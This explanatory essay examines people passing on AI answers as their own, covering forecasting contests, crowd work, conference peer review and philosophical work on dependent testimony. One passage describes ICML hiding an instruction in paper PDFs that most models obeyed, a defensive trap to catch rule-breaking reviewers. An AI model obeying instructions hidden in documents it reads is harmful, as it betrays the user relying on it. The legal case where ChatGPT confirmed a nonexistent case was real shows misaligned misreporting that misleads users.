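# Credit, skill and independent judgment when people win by passing on AI outputs

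## What does it mean to relay an AI's answer, and where can it win?

Relaying means submitting an AI system's answer as one's own judgment without assessing or changing it. A student can relay an answer to an essay question, an analyst a sales estimate, and a referee a verdict on a manuscript. For years, relaying was a poor way to compete with capable people because the AI's answers were worse than theirs. In forecasting, that has changed within about two years. Forecasting contests also score their entrants, so they are the easiest place to see how well someone can do by relaying.

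The stakes can be tiny, as in an Oscar party pool. In March 2026 a Business Insider reporter had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, fill in a ballot for one, and it beat everyone else's. One evening is weak evidence about Claude's ability, since a guest can win such a pool with a couple of lucky guesses in the minor categories. But the method takes little effort. Betting odds and critics' picks are public well before the ceremony, and a model with web search can gather them in a minute, while most guests have not looked them up.

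### Degrees of relaying

A forecasting example helps to distinguish relaying from similar practices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts how, in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a forecasting system sold by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used subagents to read websites and, after five minutes, produced an estimate of 7% with a page of reasoning and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the question's wording.

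Suppose the same question came up in a contest. An entrant who just types in 7% has fully relayed the AI's answer. Another asks both systems and enters the answer from whichever has the better record, or averages the two to get 8%. That entrant has made a decision about forecasting systems, but hasn't thought about colds. Much the same is true of someone who makes small adjustments by habit, such as rounding every answer to the nearest 5%.

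An entrant might instead read FutureSearch's argument (more than 200 viruses, fifty years of failed vaccine work, a tight timetable), think it underrates one of the new approaches, and raise the forecast to 12%. This entrant has used the AI as an adviser and made the judgment themselves. The entrant furthest from relaying writes down a number before opening any AI tool. That first number is an independent judgment because the entrant formed it without seeing or relying on the other judgments that someone will later combine it with or check it against.

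Whether someone has relayed an answer depends on whether they assessed it, which the number alone does not show. Somebody who works through the reasoning, checks a few of the sources and ends up agreeing also enters 7%, but has not relayed. Relaying is not necessarily foolish, because a person may have excellent grounds for trusting a system, such as a long public record of accurate forecasts, without assessing the particular answer they pass on.

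### How a forecasting tournament keeps score

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events. Each season it runs the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions on subjects such as the next Nepali election. The Metaculus page for the autumn 2026 edition lists $5,000 in prizes. Because entrants give probabilities, the organiser cannot simply count right answers. If someone gives an event a 7% chance and it happens, the forecast was not exactly wrong, but it should lower the entrant's score.

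The simplest way to set the cost is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 7% on the question about colds scores 0.07² = 0.0049 if infections do not halve and 0.93² = 0.8649 if they do. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

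The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

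A proper scoring rule protects against bluffing and false modesty, but not against relaying. A sensible person who thinks the AI knows more about Nepal than they do will believe roughly what the AI believes, and the rule rewards them for reporting exactly that belief, regardless of where it came from.

Metaculus ranks people with a different proper rule, which compares entrants with each other. For a yes-or-no question, the peer score takes the natural logarithm of the probability an entrant gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the other entrants' logarithms, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero is average for that field. With only two entrants, the score compares them head-to-head. If one gave 80% to the actual outcome and the other gave 70%, the first scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points. Scoring against the field helps because an absolute score depends heavily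 on how hard the questions were.

Tournament standings usually add these scores up. Metaculus says it ranks its bot tournament by the sum to encourage entrants to answer more questions and to make it harder to place well on a few lucky ones. Ranking by the sum also rewards stamina, which a relayer can get from an AI.

Contestants can also copy the crowd's forecast, which is often hard to beat, and they were tempted to do so before AI models were any good. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, which for yes-or-no questions is the median of everyone's forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In the comments on the 2026 contest that Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus, one entrant admits to skipping eight questions, partly because they had no prediction market to copy quickly. Another complains that the crowd's answers on a new question stay hidden for weeks. That delay prevents copying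 while it lasts, and Metaculus likewise hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots it was comparing them with, but organisers can't hide ChatGPT's answers from contestants in the same way.

### How AI forecasters stand against people

Relaying an AI's answers is only worthwhile if the AI would place well, and by 2025 some AIs did. In that year's Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest, the political forecaster Peter Wildeford came first. A declared bot called GreeneiBot2 came 9th of 2,975 entrants, most of them human, according to the blog's *Open Thread 419*. Another bot, metac-o1+asknews, came 11th.

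The 11th-place finish is more informative for someone who wants to relay an AI's answers. GreeneiBot2 is an elaborate program that runs several research tools in parallel. The bot that finished 11th is one of the simple house bots that Metaculus runs to compare models. Each uses an ordinary commercial model, a news search and a standard prompt that has barely changed since 2024. The prompt contains the question and a news summary, followed by instructions to give the time remaining, the status quo outcome, a scenario for each answer and a final probability. Metaculus has published the prompt, so anyone could paste it into a chat window and type the result into a contest form.

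A house bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a fair idea of how such a person would do in the Cup. In the spring 2026 edition it ranked 33rd of 1,130, inside the top 3%, by the count in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the lower half of that group. Everyone who beat it was therefore in that group, and it outranked more than a thousand people largely because it forecast on every question. Someone relaying a plain model's answers could have expected a similar result, finishing very respectably but not winning.

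The specialised systems were already doing better than that. In the same spring Cup, Preseen's AI finished third, behind two humans. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer edition at 15%. By 20 August, a bot named laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, according to standings reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places. No AI had won the Cup until that season, when AI systems finished first and second, as the news agency AFP reported in October 2026 in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

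With only fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Of the ten best humans in the spring Cup, only two were in the top ten when Astral Codex Ten looked at the summer standings in July, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. FutureEval, a Metaculus series, is a steadier measure. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

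In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the bots by 20.03 points per question. Their lead was down to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a lead of 0.26 points that summer. If the professionals give 70% to something that then happens, a 20-point deficit corresponds to the bots having said 57%, and a 0.26-point deficit to 69.8%.

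The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten. People call this a statistical tie, which is fair if they mean that the data cannot show which team is better. After a similar result in the spring, Metaculus cautioned that failing to find a difference does not show there is none.

A relayer also does not usually have ten bots from which to take a median. In the spring comparison, the best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, while the bot team trailed by 1.25. In the summer, professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, according to Wilson. The very best people are still hard to beat, but few contests include many of them.

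The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected. Its *Not So Fast* argues that some of the benchmark's supposedly harder questions can be settled from sports databases and climate records, and that nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices. Both are reasonable complaints about what the benchmark measures, but they matter less to a relayer, who gets the same points even if the AI's forecast is a repackaged market price.

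The human side of these comparisons also involves AI. Metaculus notes that its professionals use language models, and de Neufville says top forecasters already rely on AI to find information and supplement their analysis. "Pros against bots" is therefore closer to a comparison between skilled people with AI help and AI alone.

The time and money needed to relay an AI's answers depend on the system. At FutureSearch's five minutes and $8 a question, one pass through a fifty-question Cup would take a little over four hours and cost $400, which is a poor investment when the whole prize pool is $5,000. An ordinary chatbot subscription costs far less, and the disadvantage of using one is shrinking. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems and expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

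### What the rules say about bots and people

All the AI results above come from accounts openly identified as AI. Bots on Metaculus compete under registered bot accounts, which leaderboards can label, but a person who submits a model's forecast looks like any other human entrant.

Under the general contest rules of Metaculus (2025), last revised in June 2025, bots cannot win prizes unless a contest provides otherwise, but humans may use AI tools if their final submissions "reflect their own decisions and understanding". The rules do not define that phrase. On a natural reading, it includes an entrant who studied the AI's reasoning and agreed with it, and excludes the full relayer, who made a decision of a sort by trusting the AI but need not understand the question. The phrase could be read to include or exclude cases in between, such as picking among three models.

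Contests differ on whether bots can win money. Ahead of the summer 2026 season, Metaculus told bot makers that bots could enter the Metaculus Cup but not win its prizes, though they could win money in Market Pulse, a finance contest. The Cup's rule creates an awkward incentive to submit a bot's forecasts through a human account, where they could earn a share of the prize pool. The Astral Codex Ten contest invites people to run a bot account alongside their own, and the winners it listed for 2025, including bots, got about $100 each.

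Metaculus' checks on how forecasts are made apply almost entirely to bots. The bot-only *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* prohibits having a human in the loop, and it requires bot makers to include a comment explaining the reasoning behind every forecast and to let staff inspect their code. Metaculus' 2024 rules also said that a bot owner's personal forecast on a question must not influence the bot's. The general rules contain no matching checks for human accounts. Metaculus can disqualify anyone it believes has broken the rules and can ask winners for identity and eligibility documents, but the rules don't require human entrants to explain their forecasts or keep a record of how they reached them.

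Nobody appears to have publicly identified a winner of a major forecasting contest as having relayed an AI's forecasts without disclosing it. Metaculus's analyses and Astral Codex Ten's announcements report no such case, and a high place on a leaderboard is no reason to suspect one. Relaying would also be hard to detect from the forecasts themselves. On the question about colds, two AI systems and a human expert all gave forecasts between 5 and 10%, so an entrant who submitted 7% could have copied the figure or worked it out independently.

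## How often do people pass on AI answers unchanged?

Researchers can't directly observe whether someone assessed an AI answer before passing it on, so they measure things that often accompany relaying, such as text that reads like a model's, large blocks of text pasted from another window and references to books that do not exist. In experiments, they have also given people wrong answers and counted how many they passed on. The resulting rates range from about 1% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in whom the researchers studied and what they counted as AI use.

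### Paid online tasks

People who fill in surveys or summarise texts for a dollar or two have a motive to pass on AI answers, since they usually earn the same whether or not they do the thinking themselves. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Off-the-shelf AI detectors did badly on texts like these, and one caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on human summaries from an earlier study and new ones from ChatGPT, and it classified 99% of the test summaries correctly.

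The detector labelled 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. The researchers also logged keystrokes and found that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The detector labelled all five as human, which is some evidence that it doesn't mislabel human writing, though five cases are very few. Workers had pasted text into the other 41, but it was often phrases from the original abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use.

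The same group's follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated AI use on a summarising task at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved its use. But workers asked not to use it left out more of the essential keywords, so a customer who insists on human summaries may get worse ones.

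Those figures are three years old and come from a task that suits ChatGPT well. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more ordinary survey, about drones and privacy, with 250 people in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research, and 41 of 49 (84%) on MTurk.

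The MTurk figure is uncertain because about 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 may have been working together. Xu and Malkin also had no independent record of who had used AI, so they cannot give an error rate for their rules. Still, the flagged answers do look like a model's. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged across the study chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 people did, and that group was more likely to pick a friend, a relative or Taylor Swift.

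Many of the flagged people seem to have passed on AI answers for only part of the survey. On a multiple-choice question testing whether they had understood a paragraph, only 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the other respondents. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. The most likely explanation is that the flagged people pasted in AI text where the survey asked for prose and clicked carelessly through everything else.

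A looser rule gives a much higher rate. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in another Prolific study copied or pasted text. This is best treated as an upper bound, because people copy and paste for many innocent reasons.

Having an AI agent complete an entire survey alone is a more thorough form of relaying, and it still appears to be rare. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that the company had recruited 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1% of cases outside MTurk. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in a low number. But in a test, its detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey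 data?*

That low rate may not last, because agents are getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three agents ran free models on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity to run. Every agent failed at least one of the bot checks, but no single check reliably caught them all.

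### Peer review

When researchers submit a paper to a scientific conference, other researchers score it and write a review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) screened the reviews for the 2026 conference with a detector made by the company Pangram. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

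Pangram sells AI detection, so its detector's error rate matters. Emi ran the same detector on ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT came out, and it labelled no fully human review as fully AI-generated. This is a sensible test for false alarms, although people's own writing may have become more like AI writing since then. It does not measure how many AI-written reviews the detector missed.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked Pangram's labels against complaints. Among nearly 160,000 author comments, they found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. Authors often had concrete evidence in these 50 cases, such as citations to nonexistent papers, while the other eight accusations were vague. The labels therefore seem reliable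 for blatant cases. Authors do not complain about AI reviews they fail to notice, so the complaints provide little evidence of how reliable the labels are for subtler ones.

A reviewer can pass on an AI's text without its score, or its score without its text. Emi found that scores rise with the amount of AI in a review and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. If AI had only reworded the reviewers' opinions, he argues, average scores should be the same however much AI was used. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives average scores at ICLR 2026 of 4.43 for AI-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones, on a scale that goes up to 10.

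The difference could have other causes, such as AI-written reviews happening to fall on better papers. Russo Latona and colleagues (2025), in *The AI review lottery*, addressed that possibility by comparing pairs of reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2024. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review gave the higher one 53.4% of the time. But this comparison does not rule out the possibility that reviewers who are rushed or unsure of the subject are both more lenient and more likely to use AI.

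The small size of the gap also counts against Emi's conclusion. When Baumann and colleagues had AI models review 60 of the ICLR papers from scratch, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that models score ICLR papers far higher than human reviewers do. If the people who submitted fully AI-written reviews had passed on the models' scores too, their scores would probably have averaged 6 or 7, but the average was 4.43. Many of them probably chose the score themselves and had AI write the justification. They might also have used harsher prompts or different models, so this is only an inference.

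Scores in AI-written reviews also predicted the conference's decisions less well than scores in human reviews. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. When one accepted and one rejected paper were compared at random, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, against 71% for the average score from AI-written reviews. This doesn't show that the human scores were more correct, because the people who made the decisions read the reviews and may have given less weight to any that looked machine-made.

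ICLR lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. After the screening, ICLR said it would use detectors only to flag suspicious reviews for senior committee members to examine. Reviewers would face penalties, including rejection of their own papers, for very poor reviews with faults such as false claims or invented references. A reviewer who passed on a competent AI review would be hard to punish on those grounds.

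*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) checked in 2026 whether some reviewers were following a no-AI policy they had agreed to. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper, where a human reader would not see it. It directed any AI model reading the file to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer working without AI would almost never use both by chance. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

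The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers, which Agarwal and colleagues link to 398 of those reviewers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

ICML's 1% doesn't show that Pangram's 21% is too high, because ICML acted only against reviewers who had promised not to use AI. The trap was also public knowledge for almost all of the review period, so anyone who had heard of it could remove the instruction or edit out the phrases. But the cases ICML caught are closer to relaying than those Pangram flagged, because the planted phrases show that a reviewer gave the paper itself to a model and pasted in at least part of the result. Pangram's label doesn't show whether the model worked from the paper or from the reviewer's own notes.

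AAAI, another large AI conference, took the opposite approach in 2026 and supplied official AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. A conference that can produce AI reviews itself gains little from a reviewer who passes one on.

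### Lawyers and consultants

For professional work, the best-documented evidence comes from individual embarrassing incidents. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist, and the airline's lawyers noticed when they could not find them. Schwartz had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca relied on Schwartz's research and signed the brief without looking up the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

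Large firms with formal review procedures make the same mistake. In 2025 the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the welfare system. The report contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's own review had missed the problem, but Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, saw it at once because one of the nonexistent books was attributed to a colleague. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an AI model and said that the report's recommendations still stood.

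Both cases came to light because it is easy to check whether a cited book exists. A consultant who relayed a bad sales forecast would leave no evidence that is so easy to check, and one who relayed a good report would not make the news. Cases like these show that unchecked AI text reaches courts and governments, but not how often.

### Experiments with wrong answers

Experimenters can avoid much of this guesswork by controlling what the AI tells people. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with three experiments on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people in total.

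Participants answered seven questions that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. For randomly selected questions, Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

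In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. The table shows how often they submitted its answer after opening it, along with the results for the later experiments.

| Group | People | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 238 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 257 | 80.3% | 74.6% |
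| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 228 | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 212 | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 238 | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Without special pressure or incentives, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong submitted its answer 75 to 80% of the time. That overstates its influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. The wrong answers were ones that people often reach unaided, and in the first experiment, people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right.

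Accuracy is a fairer measure. On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, 14.3 percentage points less than people without it. They opened it on only 52.8% of those questions. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where they opened it (14.3 / 0.528).

On questions where the chatbot was set to be right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. Accuracy across both kinds of question averaged about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. They were also overconfident. Their confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and it was not reliably lower among people who had faced more wrong answers.

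In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They did worse overall, but the time limit had no clear effect on how well they distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

Money and feedback did help in the third experiment. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned whether they were right immediately after each question. This group submitted 57.7% of the wrong answers it saw, compared with 80.0% in the comparison group. It also submitted slightly more of the right ones, so its members were checking better rather than just becoming more suspicious of AI. Because the group received both rewards and feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Forecasters might wait months for comparable feedback, and peer reviewers may never get any.

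Even this group did worse when the chatbot was set to be wrong (45.5% correct) than on the one question they had to answer without it (64.2%). In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Participants who followed an answer may have worked through the puzzle and agreed with it, rather than simply relaying it. The chatbot was also unusual, because an ordinary one would seldom get a puzzle like the bat and ball wrong. Participants who knew that had some reason to trust it. The experiments are most informative about what happens when a normally reliable system gives a wrong answer that shows no obvious sign of error.

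### Answers that leave no text

Outside the laboratory, most of these measurements depend on wording or pasting, and neither shows who made the judgment. If a reviewer reads a paper, notes objections in Portuguese and asks a model to write them up in English, a detector may well flag the review even though the reviewer made all the judgments. The detector will probably miss a reviewer who asks a model for its verdict and passes it on in their own words. Xu and Malkin did not try to separate polished answers from wholly generated ones, because a researcher looking at the finished text cannot tell them apart.

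A multiple-choice answer or a bare probability has no wording to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that text detectors do not suit such tasks, so they look instead for statistical signs of copying across many answers. AI agents can be harder to tell from people without text. When Rilla and colleagues tested agents, the written answers differed widely from people's, but the ratings on numerical scales and the response times were much closer to human ones.

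Most contest forecasts are just probabilities, and evidence about forecasters' habits is largely anecdotal. Metaculus and de Neufville say that top forecasters use AI, but neither gives a rate or separates forecasters who use it to find news from those who submit its probability. A survey could ask forecasters whether they had settled on a forecast before seeing the AI's, but the results would depend on honest answers. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's participants on Prolific said they had not used AI, including five whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise.

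## Does a relayed opinion add any evidence?

Suppose ten entrants in a forecasting contest all put the chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040 at 7%, and some or all of them took the figure from the same AI. Anyone using their forecasts has to decide whether ten people saying 7% is better evidence than one. Philosophers were working on this problem long before chatbots existed, usually with examples about experts and their followers. They ask whether a person who believes something only because somebody else does gives an outsider any extra reason to believe it.

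A faithful copy of an answer is as accurate as the original, so an outsider who has seen neither can learn as much from the copy as from the original. The dispute is about what the copy adds for an outsider who has already seen the original.

### Gurus, followers and rumours

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and argued that counting the experts on each side can mislead. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once an outsider knows the guru's opinion, ten thousand followers who share it are no further reason to accept it. Similarly, hearing a story from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four are uncritically repeating the same rumour.

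The followers hold the same beliefs as the guru, so they are right exactly as often and can't be dismissed as less reliable than the guru. Goldman points out that this is a problem for a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. Under that model, every follower would move the outsider further towards the guru's view.

Goldman's proof uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds (an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1). The outsider multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If X says that a claim is true and Y agrees, the likelihood ratio is the product of two parts:

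X's part = P(X says so | true) / P(X says so | false)

Y's part = P(Y agrees | X says so, true) / P(Y agrees | X says so, false)

The vertical bar means "given that". If Y repeats whatever X says, Y is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false. Y's factor is then 1/1 = 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged.

For example, suppose an outsider first thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and knows that X is right 80% of the time. When X says the claim is true, the odds go from even to 4 to 1 (0.8/0.2), or 80%. If Y works separately and is also right 80% of the time, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Y copies X, the outsider should stay at 80%, however many more people copy X. The table adds two other kinds of second person.

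| Second person | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Y's part of the ratio | Outsider's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works separately, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies X at random 40% of the time, otherwise silent | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks X's answer and catches half the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 89% |

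The random copier illustrates that Goldman's result covers more than slavish followers. Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. The opinion of a non-discriminating reflector adds no evidence beyond X's, even if Y follows X only occasionally.

Y can add more evidence in two ways. Y can work separately from X, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or Y can start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail, as the checker in the last row does. A very good checker's agreement can be stronger evidence than the agreement of someone who works separately. If Y caught 90% of X's mistakes and never rejected a correct answer, Y's agreement would raise the outsider's confidence in X's answer from 80% to about 98%.

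Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments give a rough idea of how well people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, people who opened the chatbot were 1.16 times as likely to submit its answer when it was right as when it was wrong. If people did the same with a chatbot known to be right 80% of the time, one person's agreement would raise an outsider's confidence from 80% to about 82%. In the group that received rewards and feedback, the ratio was 1.60, which would raise the outsider's confidence to about 86%. People may do better on questions that are not designed to mislead them. But even in the group with rewards and feedback, a person's agreement would add much less than a separate, equally reliable source.

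### People who vet their source

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. His main example is weather forecasting. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather and still be good at recognising a competent meteorologist. If sensible people who know the meteorologist's record accept the forecast, that is a reason to think the meteorologist is reliable, and so to believe the forecast. The fullest account of the objection here is in Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*.

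Coady thinks Goldman's proof overlooks this because it assumes that the outsider's probabilities stay fixed. Those probabilities measure what it is rational for the outsider to believe, which can change when the outsider learns who trusts X. Coady also suggests that such followers' opinions might be weaker evidence if they thought more for themselves. For example, a bad meteorologist who adjusts a good one's forecast will probably make it worse.

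A numerical example shows how much vetting can add. Suppose X is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. The outsider can't tell which. If the chance of frost was 50% beforehand and X predicts frost, the outsider should raise it to 70%. Y hasn't thought about the weather but has studied X's record, and can tell good forecasters from useless ones 80% of the time. Y repeats X's forecast only after judging X to be good, and otherwise says nothing. If Y repeats the forecast, the outsider should raise the chance of frost to 82%.

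This doesn't refute Goldman's formula. In the example, Y repeats 59% of X's correct forecasts but only 30% of the wrong ones, because a larger share of the wrong ones comes from useless forecasters, whom Y usually ignores. Y therefore discriminates in Goldman's sense without examining any particular forecast. Coady's objection is better read as showing that many apparent parrots do discriminate in this sense.

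If more and more people vetted X separately and all approved, the outsider would become nearly certain that X was a good forecaster. But good forecasters are right only 90% of the time, so the outsider's confidence in frost could approach 90% but never pass it. People who looked at the sky themselves could raise it above 90%.

Coady does find some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. After a few matching choices, everyone else may reasonably ignore their own information and follow, but then a hundred matching choices are evidence only of what the first few people knew. Similarly, somebody who knows a little about Nepali politics but relays an AI's forecast of the election withholds their own knowledge from everyone else.

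Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in a 2013 essay on disagreement between epistemic peers, people with roughly equal evidence and equal ability to judge it. Many philosophers assume that disagreement from several people counts for more than disagreement from one only if their beliefs are independent of one another. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in their *Introduction* to a book on disagreement, describe Lackey's essay as an argument against that assumption.

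Lackey distinguishes two ways of depending on someone else. In autonomous dependence, you assess how reliable your source is, watch for reasons to doubt it and compare what it tells you with what you already believe. In non-autonomous dependence, you accept whatever your source tells you, as a very young child does with its parents.

Alves and Posselt adapt an example of Lackey's to a dispute about whether a pizza contains gluten. Two food analysts, Catarina and Daniel, test it, and only Catarina finds gluten. A third analyst, Abigail, runs no tests but sides with Catarina because she knows and trusts Catarina's work and the result fits what she knows about food analysis. Abigail's belief depends entirely on Catarina's report. But she might have known of a fault in Catarina's methods or found the result implausible, and an outsider can infer from her agreement that she did not. Lackey concludes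 that Abigail's agreement adds support for Catarina's finding.

Lackey accepts that Abigail would add nothing if she just parroted Catarina, but argues that Abigail would then not be forming beliefs rationally and so would not be Catarina's peer. On this view, a peer's opinion counts even if it depends on someone else's, because a dependent person who is not autonomous is not a peer.

### The exam and the chickens

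Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, defends the older view with the case of a student cheating in a logic exam. The student, stuck on a problem, looks at the answers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has written "not-p", while Beth and Chad have written "p". Other things being equal, the student should go with p. But if the student saw Chad copy from Beth, the evidence looks more like one opinion against one.

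Barnett's first point against Lackey is that "peers" can mean people who are equally likely to form a rational belief or people who are equally likely to form a correct one. If Chad copies everything from Beth, he is less rational than she is but just as accurate. He is therefore her peer in the second sense, yet his answer adds no evidence, which must be because it depends on hers. Barnett grants that this does not refute Lackey, who explicitly defines peers by their evidence and reasoning.

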